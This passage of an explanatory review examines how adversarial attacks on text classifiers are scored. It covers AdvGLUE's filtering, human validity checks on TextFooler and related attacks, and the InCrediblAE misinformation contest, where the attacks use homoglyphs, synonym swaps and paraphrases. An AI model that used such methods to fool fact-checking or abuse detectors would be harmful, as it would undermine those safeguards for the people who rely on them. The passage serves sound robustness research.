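The annotators were co-authors of the paper, but they didn't know which attack had produced each rewrite. Roth and colleagues warn that label-preservation rates vary with the annotators' instructions and strictness, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

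Multiplying the ASR by 59 percent may lower it too much, because an original needs only one valid flip to count as a success. In the version with the 88.1 percent ASR, an average of 27.6 of the 48 candidates for each original succeeded. If each of those had an independent 59 percent chance of being valid, nearly every original with a flip would have at least one valid flip, and the adjusted rate would stay close to 88 percent. If all the flips for an original relied on the same phrase, such as "will benefit from", they would be valid or invalid together, and the adjusted rate would be about 52 percent. The repeated phrases suggest that the rate is closer to 52 percent, but confirming this would require counting the originals with at least one valid flip.

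Training against a classifier doesn't always do this much damage. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2019) also used reinforcement learning, and 94.6 percent of the human labels for 100 successful examples matched the gold label. The program often introduced misspellings, which rarely change the opinion a text expresses. The workers who labeled the examples also saw the original text beside each one, which may have nudged them towards its label.

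### Counting the best of many attempts

The trained paraphraser had 48 candidates per original, which makes its ASR hard to compare with that of an attack that gets one try. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a January 2026 paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues on safety tests of generative AI systems, gives an extreme case in which an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that success rates for one attempt and for the best of many measure different things, and that comparing them gives little evidence about which method is better. They recommend giving a simple baseline the same number of attempts. Roth and colleagues did this by giving their untrained paraphraser 48 candidates per original as well.

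The best-of-many rate depends on how the chance per attempt varies across originals, not just on its average. In the earlier example, ten independent tries with a 10 percent chance each flipped 65 percent of originals. If half of the originals had a 20 percent chance per try and the other half had none, the average would still be 10 percent, but ten tries would flip only 45 percent.

More attempts also create more chances for an invalid flip. With 48 independent candidates per original, a paraphraser that changes the true label only 5 percent of the time would produce at least one changed label for about 91 percent of originals. A perfect classifier would correctly change its prediction in each of those cases, and the attack's reported ASR against it would be about 91 percent.

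## Are nine in ten adversarial examples invalid?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarial GLUE* that most attacks are prone to producing invalid examples, and that around 90 percent of the examples either change the original meaning or also mislead human annotators. If 90 percent were invalid, correcting for validity would eliminate most published success rates. But in the five attacks with a full breakdown, all word-level, automatic filters removed about four-fifths of the examples before annotators saw them, mostly for a reason that does not indicate whether they were valid. Annotators rejected 63 percent of the rest.

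### How the filtering worked

Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of GLUE, a widely used set of language-understanding tests. Its five tasks are classifying sentiment (SST-2), judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing (QQP), judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI), and textual entailment with three labels (MNLI) and with two (RTE).

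The procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers attacked three classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models) using texts from GLUE. They ran five word-level attacks and three sentence-level ones: the paraphraser SCPN, T3 and AdvFever.
2. An example that fooled one classifier stayed in only if it also fooled the other two.
3. A similarity filter dropped word-level examples in which the attack had changed more than 15 percent of the words. For sentence-level attacks, it kept the examples with the highest automatic scores for similarity in meaning.
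4. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. It entered the benchmark if at least four of them agreed and the majority label matched the original one.

Workers qualified for the last step by correctly labelling at least 85 percent of 20 ordinary GLUE examples. They chose task labels, so nobody directly judged whether an example had kept its meaning, although the 90 percent claim is partly about meaning.

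Wang and colleagues measure the losses with two figures. The curated ASR counts only flips that survive every filter:

curated ASR = (correctly classified originals with a surviving flip) / (all correctly classified originals)

filter rate = 1 − curated ASR / ASR

The filter rate is the share of flips that the procedure removed. For SCPN on SST-2, it is 1 − 6.88/65.37, or about 89 percent. The 90 percent claim is based on these rates, so it applies only to flips, not to everything the attacks produced. The next table gives the ASR and curated ASR for the sentence-level attacks, in percent, averaged over the three classifiers.

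| Task | SCPN | T3 | AdvFever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 65.37 → 6.88 | 97.69 → 10.45 | 0.57 → 0.23 |
| MNLI | 87.73 → 6.75 | 91.23 → 3.41 | 2.25 → 0.30 |
| RTE | 88.45 → 8.30 | 92.39 → 7.05 | 6.62 → 2.53 |
| QNLI | 67.37 → 3.90 | 96.41 → 7.59 | 0.97 → 0.00 |
| QQP | 44.37 → 1.50 | 48.20 → 1.47 | 0.30 → 0.00 |

T3 uses its access to the classifier's internals to adjust the numbers that represent a sentence's structure until the resulting sentence fools the classifier. AdvFever rewrites sentences with 23 fixed templates that are supposed to preserve meaning, and it rarely changed a classifier's answer. On SST-2 it succeeded on 0.57 percent of the 872 sentences, or about five, so its filter rates of 60 to 100 percent mean very little.

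The curated ASR equals the validity-adjusted success rate only if every flip that the filters removed was invalid.

### What each filter removed

Wang and colleagues publish the losses at each step for the five word-level attacks but not for the sentence-level ones. For each word-level attack, 100 flips divide as follows, averaged over the five tasks.

| Attack | Failed to fool all three classifiers | Too many words changed | Fewer than four annotators agreed | Annotators agreed on another label | Kept |
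| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextBugger | 52.7 | 30.8 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10.4 |
| CompAttack | 48.6 | 27.2 | 9.8 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| SememePSO | 52.9 | 26.9 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| TextFooler | 60.7 | 21.4 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 58.1 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Average | 54.6 | 25.9 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 7.2 |

On average, the automatic filters removed about 80 of every 100 flips. The paper's text gives a range of 60 to 80 percent, but its breakdown by attack and task shows 73 to 90 percent. Annotators saw the remaining 20 or so. They failed to agree on about 40 percent of those and agreed on a different label for about 23 percent, consistent with the paper's ranges of 30 to 40 percent and 20 to 30 percent, respectively.

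Requiring flips to fool all three classifiers removed more than half of all flips. This filter makes sense for a benchmark meant to be hard for models in general, but it doesn't test validity. If a rewrite fools BERT but RoBERTa still gives the original label, that is, if anything, mild evidence that the label is still correct.

The limit on changed words has more to do with validity, but it is crude. In a six-word sentence, changing even one word exceeds the limit. TextBugger mostly introduces typos, such as a space in the middle of "huge", and it lost more flips to the limit than any other attack. Yet annotators accepted 63 percent of the TextBugger examples that reached them, against 30 to 34 percent for the other four attacks. Many of the misspelled texts that the limit removed were probably still easy to label.

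People rejected about 12 of every 100 flips and accepted about 7. Nobody labelled the other 80 or so. The invalid share could therefore be anywhere from 12 percent, if all of those were valid, to 93 percent, if none were. The published claim is close to the upper end of that range because it counts every unlabelled flip as invalid.

The 63 percent of examples that were rejected probably include some valid ones too. The four-vote rule rejects a text even if three of the five annotators chose the original label. Wang and colleagues also gave qualified workers 100 unaltered examples per task, and the majority vote differed from the gold label on 5 percent for SST-2 and 15 percent for MNLI. The average over the five tasks was about 9 percent. So part of the 23 percent with a "changed" label may be ordinary disagreement with the dataset's labels.

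### Would the unlabelled flips have been worse?

The texts that the similarity filter removed before anyone saw them may well have been invalid, because they were the most heavily altered. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, found in their own annotation experiments that texts with more changes are less likely to be valid. Annotators might therefore reject more than 63 percent of unfiltered adversarial examples.

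The requirement to fool all three classifiers probably has the opposite effect. When a rewrite changes the correct label, every good classifier should change its answer, so invalid flips pass this filter easily. Suppose, as an invented example, that BERT changes its answer on 100 rewrites, and the correct label has changed for 20 of them. If the other two classifiers also change their answers on 18 of those 20 rewrites but on only 32 of the 80 valid ones, the filter passes 50 flips, and the invalid share rises from 20 to 36 percent. Without labels for the removed flips, there is no way to tell which of the two effects was larger.

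Two other studies had people judge examples from some of the same attacks, but without AdvGLUE's filters. Chen and colleagues hired annotators to judge examples from three attacks, including BERT-ATTACK and SememePSO. The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues also covered those two, with SememePSO listed as PSO.

| Measure | BERT-ATTACK | SememePSO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips that passed all of AdvGLUE's filters (SST-2) | 10% | 9% |
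| Flips that AdvGLUE's annotators accepted, of those they saw (SST-2) | 48% | 35% |
| Examples that Chen and colleagues' annotators judged valid | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Judgements that matched the gold label in the 2023 survey | 71% | 64% |

The results differ partly because readers answered different questions. Chen and colleagues set the strictest test, counting an example as invalid if its label or its meaning had changed. The survey counted individual readers' choices between two labels, so guessing would have produced about 50 percent. AdvGLUE's rule, which required four votes out of five, falls between the two in strictness. Even the strictest test accepted two to three times as many examples as the claim that 90 percent are invalid would suggest.

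People have rejected about nine in ten adversarial examples elsewhere. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes a contest entry that combined several attack methods. Manual scoring found that only 11 percent of its examples preserved the original meaning, and the team's own reading of a subset put the figure at about 15 percent. Some of the failures had lost or added information, and a few contained French words or nonsense. The word-level BeamAttack scored 7 percent on the same kind of question. So some attacks can fail to preserve meaning in about 90 percent of their examples, but AdvGLUE's annotators didn't measure meaning preservation.

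### What the figure means for paraphrases

SCPN is the only program in the AdvGLUE study built to paraphrase whole sentences, and there is no published breakdown of its discarded examples. Unlike the others, its similarity filter kept the highest-scoring examples instead of applying a fixed limit, so some faithful paraphrases may have been dropped only because others scored higher.

A rough estimate for SST-2 is still possible. If annotators had accepted about 46 percent of SCPN's flips, the same share as for the word-level flips they saw on that task, the validity-adjusted success rate would be 65.37 × 0.46, or about 30 percent. The 2018 crowd workers matched the gold label on 77 percent of SCPN's flips on the same collection of reviews. Using that share instead would give about 50 percent.

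Both estimates have weaknesses. The first takes its valid share from word-level attacks. The second is based on individual labels instead of a four-vote rule, and on an older, less accurate classifier, whose flips are probably valid more often. But both are several times the curated ASR of 6.88 percent and well below the raw ASR of 65.37 percent.

### How later studies have used AdvGLUE

Chen and colleagues cite AdvGLUE, along with other studies, as evidence that successful attacks contain many invalid examples. That is a fair reading whatever the exact figure is. Other researchers have mostly used the benchmark to test newer models on the examples it kept.

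Each surviving example had to fool BERT and RoBERTa, which almost guarantees that similar models will score badly. A larger version of BERT got 33.68 percent on AdvGLUE, which is below chance, and 85.76 percent on ordinary GLUE. By July 2022, the best score on AdvGLUE's online leaderboard was 65.45 percent.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested two OpenAI models that were not used in the selection. With the best of three prompts, GPT-4 scored 78.41 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 67.37 percent. GPT-4 scored 88.32 percent on the matching unaltered texts, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by about 10 points. SCPN's paraphrases had the highest reported success rate against GPT-4 of any attack in the set, at 37.5 percent. However, *DecodingTrust* treats the success rate as one minus accuracy, so this figure would include texts whose originals GPT-4 would also have got wrong.

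Some of the remaining errors may be in the benchmark. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the classifier originally had to compare "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?" with "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" The gold label is "not equivalent" because the ages differ. A sentence-level attack replaced the second question with "You can learn MMA at 24?", which means practically the same as the first, so the classifiers that answered "equivalent" seem to have been right. The filters evidently let some invalid examples through while removing many valid ones.

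About 35 percent of the 4,978 test examples also did not go through the filtering. These include sentences with a random web address or "and true is true" added, and examples that people wrote for earlier datasets. Wang and colleagues considered them valid by definition or because earlier annotators had checked them. The benchmark's website nevertheless says that annotators highly agree on every example.

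Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *aiXamine*, tested models that were current in April 2025 on 576 examples from AdvGLUE's smaller development set.

| Model | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 | 79.7% | 53.7% | 90.1% | 75.0% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.6% | 77.7% | 87.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 50.4% | 90.1% | 77.0% | 71.8% |
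| DeepSeek Chat | 63.5% | 74.4% | 91.4% | 79.1% | 75.6% |

The SST-2 scores come from 148 sentences, so each has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points. The scores can also depend as much on formatting as on understanding. Two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0 and 2.7 percent on SST-2, where guessing would give about 50 percent, so they probably failed to answer in the required form.

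These scores aren't directly comparable with those in *DecodingTrust*, which used the larger test set. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) had to use the development set because the test set was still secret. The benchmark's creators released the test set with its annotations in January 2024, so newer models may have been trained on the examples and their labels.

*DecodingTrust* also introduced AdvGLUE++, a much larger set of 38,054 texts. The researchers ran the word-level attacks against three open language models, but they describe no human filtering like AdvGLUE's. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which tests compressed language models, still uses this set and says that the attacks "largely preserve" the meaning of the inputs. It names TextFooler and SememePSO among these attacks, and AdvGLUE's annotators rejected about two-thirds of the examples they saw from each.

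GPT-4's results on the Quora questions suggest that the missing check matters. GPT-4 answered 92 percent correctly on AdvGLUE but only 23 percent on the AdvGLUE++ texts written to fool Alpaca, one of the three open models. Guessing would give about 50 percent on a yes-or-no task, and nobody had tailored these texts to GPT-4. The attacks may have transferred unusually well, but changing one word in one of two matching questions can also easily give them different meanings. GPT-4 would then be marked wrong for correctly answering that they don't match.

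## Does human checking change which attack looks strongest?

Human checking can almost reverse a ranking of attacks. In the 2024 InCrediblAE contest, six teams attacked misinformation classifiers. As Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, people checked 100 successful rewrites from each team. The team with the best automatic score had preserved the original meaning in only 11 percent of its rewrites, while the team with the worst score had preserved it in 99 percent.

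The contest, like most studies that have recomputed success rates or rankings, tested word-level and character-level attacks. Their percentages don't apply to paraphrases, but the success rate is calculated the same way for every kind of attack, so these studies show when a correction is likely to change the ranking. The main example for paraphrases is the small study by Roth and colleagues, in which a trained paraphraser overtook a word-level attack after correction.

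If v is again an attack's share of valid flips, an attack A with a lower ASR than attack B overtakes it after correction if

v_A / v_B > ASR_B / ASR_A

If attack B flips the classifier's answer twice as often as attack A, then A needs more than twice B's valid share to rank higher after human checking. No ASR can exceed 100 percent, so attacks that almost always succeed have nearly equal rates, and their order after checking depends on their valid shares.

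### Stricter limits on similarity

Morris and colleagues studied two attacks that swap words for synonyms. TextFooler replaces words greedily, starting with those that most affect the classifier's output. GeneticAttack keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most promising ones. The researchers drew 100 successful examples for each pairing of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings per example. Crowd workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning.

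Morris and colleagues proposed an average rating of 4 ("agree") as the minimum for preserved meaning. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" the two texts were, which inflates scores for this kind of attack because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words.

TextFooler automatically limited how far a rewrite could move from the original by scoring the similarity of words and sentences, with 1 for a perfect match. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to reset these limits. Based on judgements of word pairs, they raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. Workers then rated 100 examples at each of five limits on sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and on average they agreed that the examples at 0.98 kept their meaning. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted,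 is TextFooler with these two limits and a grammar checker.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | ASR, TextFooler | ASR, TFAdjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (textual entailment) | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
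| MNLI (textual entailment) | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the limit on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed that limit and kept the other checks, the success rate rose again to between 53 and 87 percent. Removing the grammar checker raised it by less than 2 points.

Not all of the fall is inflation. The limits reject replacements that a program scores too low, including some that people would accept. For example, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would probably accept, but TFAdjusted found no permitted flip for that review. The limits can also lead to new valid flips, because they apply at every step of the search, and an attack that is blocked from using an invalid flip may go on to find a valid one.

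Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, had people judge successful examples from both TextFooler and TFAdjusted, so the two kinds of loss can be measured separately. Five annotators, all native or highly proficient English speakers, rated how similar in meaning each pair of texts was on a scale from 1 to 4, with instructions to ignore typos and grammar. A rewrite passed if its average score was at least 2.5. The researchers sampled up to 100 successes for each version of an attack and reported a "real ASR". Its published values match the validity-adjusted success rate when the validity condition is preserved meaning. On Yelp reviews, TextFooler had an ASR of 90.5 percent, but only 8 of 100 successes passed, so its real ASR was 7.2 percent.

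On short film reviews from the same collection that Morris and colleagues used, both attacks ran with BERTScore, a program that compares sentences, as their similarity check. The results were as follows:

| | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASR | 92.7% | 5.7% | 87.0 points |
| Flips that people accepted | 38.9% | 5.1% | 33.8 points |
| Flips that people rejected | 53.8% | 0.6% | 53.2 points |

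Roughly three-fifths of the fall came from invalid flips, and the rest from flips that people had accepted as valid. The stricter limits removed almost all the invalid flips, but also nearly nine in ten of the valid ones. Herel and colleagues used a more lenient standard than an average of 4 out of 5, so some of the 34 points would count as invalid under the 4-out-of-5 rule. Even so, TFAdjusted's low success rate clearly understates how often TextFooler finds a valid flip in these reviews.

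### Rankings that depend on the filter

TextFooler's published success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, but it accepted replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, whereas GeneticAttack required 0.75. The higher rates therefore did not necessarily mean that TextFooler's search was better. Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits and ran them on 1,000 short film reviews.

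| Limits | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler's original limits | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| TFAdjusted's limits | 10.6% | 12.0% |

GeneticAttack's search did better in both comparisons, although the gap under the stricter limits is small enough to be chance. TextFooler had led because its limits were looser. But TextFooler's search needs far fewer queries to the classifier, averaging 77 per review under the original limits, compared with 3,226 for GeneticAttack's.

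A looser limit on words doesn't necessarily produce worse text. Workers rated TextFooler's examples above GeneticAttack's, and Morris and colleagues suspect this was because TextFooler also checks whole sentences. The setting of one automatic limit is therefore a poor substitute for human ratings when comparing two attacks.

Herel and colleagues changed only TextFooler's sentence check. They compared the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which TextFooler normally uses, with BERTScore and their own program, SPE. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the real ASR.

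| Dataset | USE | BERTScore | SPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% → 20.4% | 64.2% → 18.6% | 68.3% → 30.7% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% → 27.0% | 65.8% → 37.5% | 65.6% → 45.9% |
| Short film reviews | 96.4% → 41.5% | 92.7% → 38.9% | 89.0% → 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% → 7.2% | 89.8% → 7.2% | 87.4% → 36.7% |

On all four datasets, the USE filter had the highest ASR, but the SPE filter had the highest real ASR. On hate speech, ranking the filters by real ASR instead of ASR reversed the entire order.

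USE often misses a reversal of meaning. It gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, slightly more than the 0.89 it gives to "good" and "tasty". Herel and colleagues attribute this to training based on context, which also puts "cheap" close to "pricey". SPE, which averages the internal representations of seven classifiers trained on labelled texts, gives the first pair 0.63 and the second 0.95.

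Two of those seven classifiers were trained on Yelp reviews and on film reviews from SST-2. SPE can therefore detect sentiment changes in the two review datasets partly because it was trained on a very similar task. This may help explain why its advantage was largest on Yelp. But SPE also did better on the tweets, even though none of its classifiers was trained on offensive language or hate speech, so the benefit isn't limited to tasks like those it was trained on.

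According to the paper's summary, up to 70 percent of the examples from existing attacks should be discarded. But the paper's annotators rejected 92 of the 100 Yelp examples they saw from TextFooler with USE, which implies a higher maximum.

### When the leader stays the same

If human checking removes a similar share of each attack's successes, it lowers every success rate but leaves the ranking mostly unchanged. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) provides the data to test this, with 1.5 million successful word-level and character-level attacks on classifiers of sentiment and abusive language. Five crowd workers rated each altered text in a subset of 5,581 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "strongly positive" for sentiment and "strongly toxic" for abuse. A text counted as keeping its label if its median rating was on the correct side of 3, or exactly 3 for tweets labeled neutral.

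Overall, 67.6 percent of the texts kept their label. The share was between 48 and 52 percent on the three sentiment datasets and about 81 percent on the three abuse datasets. Across all six datasets, it ranged from 61.1 to 73.9 percent depending on the attack. With shares this close, human checking can move one attack ahead of another only if the other's original ASR is less than 21 percent higher, for example 60 percent against 50.

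Within a single dataset, the shares differ more. Multiplying each attack's ASR by its label-preservation rate gives these leaders:

| Dataset | Highest ASR | Highest ASR × label preservation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change tweets | TextFooler, 92% | TextFooler, 50% |
| IMDB film reviews | VIPER, 88% | DeepWordBug, 59% |
| SST-2 film reviews | TextFooler, 94% | DeepWordBug, 46% |
| Wikipedia comments | TextFooler, 82% | DeepWordBug, 66% |
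| Hatebase tweets | TextFooler, 83% | TextFooler, 68% |
| Civil Comments | DeepWordBug, 99% | DeepWordBug, 83% |

Human checking changes which attack looks strongest on three of the six datasets, but only the change on IMDB is convincingly large. There, VIPER, which replaces characters with similar-looking ones, kept the label in 35 percent of its examples, while DeepWordBug, which adds, removes or swaps characters, kept it in 80 percent. The other two changes depend on gaps that could easily be due to chance, because each preservation rate comes from about 90 texts. The number of successes also suggests that the attacks didn't all run on the same original texts, which makes their success rates less comparable.

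The sentiment figures are surprisingly low. One of the attacks only introduces spelling mistakes, such as "amateirish" for "amateurish", yet workers labelled just 50 percent of its IMDB reviews correctly. A few typos are unlikely to change the sentiment of half of these reviews. TextFooler kept the label in only 41 percent of its IMDB examples here, compared with 93 percent of its successful attacks on film reviews in the study by Mozes and colleagues. That study excluded texts with an average rating of exactly 3, whereas Asthana and colleagues counted a median of 3 as a lost label for positive and negative texts. Workers may also have disagreed with many of the labels before any attack, but this can't be checked because the sample included no unaltered texts.

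The abuse figures may be wrong in the other direction. Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic texts, since people who post abuse want it to pass as harmless. A worker who called every text toxic would therefore have produced a preservation rate of 100 percent. Checking the meaning would probably have rejected more examples on both tasks.

### How InCrediblAE scored attacks automatically

The InCrediblAE teams attacked three classifiers on each of five tasks: fact-checking and the detection of hyperpartisan news, propaganda, rumours and false claims about COVID-19. The first ranking used the BODEGA score, which multiplies three numbers for each text:

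BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the classifier changes its answer and 0 otherwise. BLEURT, a program trained to compare sentences, supplies the semantic score. The character score is

1 − (number of character edits) / (length of the longer text)

An edit adds, removes or replaces one character. A score of 1 would mean that the classifier's answer changed without any edits to the text. An attack's score on a task is the average over all texts, and the ranking uses the average over the 15 combinations of task and classifier.

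In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła and colleagues explain that they multiply the scores instead of setting a minimum similarity because no single minimum guarantees a valid label on every task. A news article, for example, can absorb more altered words than a one-sentence claim. A rewrite that moves further from the original scores lower, but it still gets some credit even if the changed words determined the correct label.

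### How people reversed the ranking

The organisers ran the human check on the fact-checking task, using attacks on a RoBERTa classifier they had trained to resist them. They drew 100 successful rewrites at random from each team. One contest participant and one organiser saw each rewrite beside its original, with the differences highlighted, and judged whether it kept the meaning, changed it or made no sense. A third person resolved disagreements.

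The last column shows each team's success rate in this setting multiplied by the share of its rewrites that kept the original meaning. The success rate counts every text for which the classifier's label changed, including any it had labelled incorrectly at first.

| Team | BODEGA score, whole contest | Success rate, fact-checking | Kept the meaning | Success × meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
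| OpenFact | 0.746 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.707 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.486 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.478 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.385 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.351 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Four teams had a perfect success rate, but their corrected rates range from 7 to 62 percent. MMU_NLP has the highest corrected rate, about 65 percent, although with 100 judgements per team its lead over TurQUaz could be due to chance. The gap between the top three and bottom three teams is far too large to be due to chance. The reversal is just as strong when the automatic score covers only this classifier and task. TextTrojaners had the best score by that measure, 0.82, but ranked last after the correction.

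The teams in the new top three all changed characters. SINAI used homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike, such as the digit 1 and the letter l. MMU_NLP combined homoglyphs with word replacement. TurQUaz also split words with spaces, which sometimes made the text nonsensical. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that homoglyphs visually deceive annotators. But the annotators saw the differences highlighted, so a simpler explanation is that they noticed the odd characters and correctly judged that the meaning hadn't changed.

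The teams that mainly replaced whole words did badly. Palöri and TextTrojaners both used a language model to suggest words that fit the context, and TextTrojaners could also delete words. For fact-checking, OpenFact used CLARE, the attack that turned "I love this place" into "I hate this place" in the study by Lei and colleagues.

### Why OpenFact's similarity scores were high

OpenFact's rewrites had an average semantic score of 0.82 in this setting, but people accepted only 11 percent of them. The team read some of its own examples and reports in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* that about half introduced false information. For example, "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". Another quarter reversed a statement, as in the change from "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack".

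The team gives two reasons for the gap. BLEURT may be less sensitive than a person to changes in meaning. It also compares long texts sentence by sentence and averages the results, whereas an annotator judges the whole text. The team adds that its 2,231 examples average about six sentences each, so most of a text usually kept its meaning even if one sentence didn't.

The second reason is convincing, but it doesn't defend the rewrites. On fact-checking, the BODEGA program divides a text only into the claim and the evidence, then averages their scores. This average understates the damage to the claim when an attack leaves the evidence alone, because the evidence then scores about 1 and a claim score of only about 0.64 is enough to bring the average to 0.82.

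The average of six sentences covers all five tasks, including long news articles and tweet threads, but people judged only fact-checking, where the claim is a single sentence. Keeping most of the text therefore matters little if the attack changed the claim.

### Would the reversal hold on other tasks?

Przybyła and colleagues warn that fact-checking is an outlier because every word matters. The annotators' instructions also listed altered names, years and locations as examples of changed meaning. People might accept many more of OpenFact's rewrites on a task where such details matter less.

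An earlier manual check supports part of this warning. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* examined the 20 examples with the highest BODEGA scores on each of four tasks, looking for changes large enough that the original label might no longer apply. All the examples came from BERT-ATTACK against a small, relatively weak classifier.

| Task | Examples with a large change in meaning |
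| --- | --- |
| Propaganda | 0 of 20 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 1 of 20 |
| Fact-checking | 5 of 20 |
| Rumours | 8 of 20 |

Rumours did worst, and fact-checking did worse than news and propaganda. A rumour thread often states its main content only in the first message, so changing a word or two of that message can change the meaning of the whole thread. News articles repeat themselves, so changing one sentence rarely changes the overall message. These were the best-scoring examples, so a random sample would probably have included more failures.

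The reversal is firm for fact-checking but uncertain on other tasks, because the contest had no human judgements for rumours or hyperpartisan news. Against the same RoBERTa classifier, SINAI changed the answer on only 10 percent of rumour threads, while OpenFact did so on 71 percent. Even if every SINAI rewrite was valid, OpenFact would still rank higher if more than about 14 percent of its rewrites were valid. On hyperpartisan news, OpenFact changed the answer on 99 percent of articles and MMU_NLP on 77 percent. To be sure of beating MMU_NLP, OpenFact would need about 78 percent of its rewrites to be valid, which is plausible for long articles.

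The annotators also judged only the text's meaning, not how natural it looked, so SINAI's 99 percent includes any text whose odd-looking letters would make readers suspicious. The organisers acknowledge this limitation.

### What the automatic score does to paraphrases

The BODEGA score can also underrate a paraphrase attack, because it penalises new wording even when the meaning stays the same. Moving a clause from the end of a sentence to the beginning counts as deleting and retyping most of its characters. A faithful paraphrase that flips the answer, with a semantic score of 0.9 and a character score of 0.4, would score only 0.36, the two multiplied together. OpenFact averaged 0.80 on the fact-checking texts, even though people rejected 89 percent of its sampled rewrites there.

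Przybyła and colleagues included the paraphraser SCPN in their earlier tests. On fact-checking, it changed the classifiers' answers on 66 percent of texts, more than twice DeepWordBug's 31 percent, but its overall score was 0.07, compared with DeepWordBug's 0.26. SCPN's semantic score was 0.30 and its character score was 0.33. The low semantic score suggests that many of the paraphrases were bad, but the character score would have lowered the overall score for good paraphrases too. The manual check covered only BERT-ATTACK, so the share of SCPN's paraphrases that were valid on these tasks is unknown.

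The contest offers no test of paraphrases. TurQUaz tried prompting Llama 3 and Mistral to paraphrase the texts, but neither model outperformed the team's character-level method, which the team submitted instead. If the team compared them by BODEGA score, the comparison disadvantaged the paraphrases.

A later study of rewrites by language models, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), cites the mismatch in InCrediblAE as its reason for using human judges. Two annotators compared rewrites from different attacks and chose which better preserved the meaning and which read more naturally. This comparison doesn't penalise a paraphrase for its new wording, but it can only rank the attacks, because the better of two rewrites may still be invalid. Correcting a success rate requires judging separately whether each rewrite that changed the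 classifier's decision is valid.

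## What does it mean when annotators disagree?

Annotators may disagree about a rewrite because one of them was careless, the attack garbled the text, or the sentence supports two readings. Crowd workers who agreed well on ordinary sentences agreed far less on attacked ones, so attacks probably make many texts harder to label. The attack success rate a study reports therefore depends partly on how it combines annotators' labels and how it handles texts they disagree on.

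### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label reviews by tossing coins will agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa allows for this by comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs who agree, averaged over all texts. Pₑ is the share who would agree if everyone picked labels at random in the overall proportions, which is the sum of the squared proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In this invented example, five annotators label four reviews:

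| Review | Positive votes | Negative votes | Agreeing pairs, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Of the 40 pairs, 32 agree, so P is 0.8. Half the votes are positive, so Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If reviews C and D had received 4 and 5 positive votes instead, P would still be 0.8, but 90 percent of all votes would be positive, which would raise Pₑ to 0.82 and lower kappa to −0.11.

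The formula for kappa doesn't use the gold label. If an attack turns "I love this place" into "I hate this place", all five annotators will answer "negative" and agree perfectly. A low kappa therefore points to unclear texts rather than clear texts whose label has changed.

Wang and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa for AdvGLUE's qualified workers separately on 100 unaltered texts per task and on the attacked texts the workers received.

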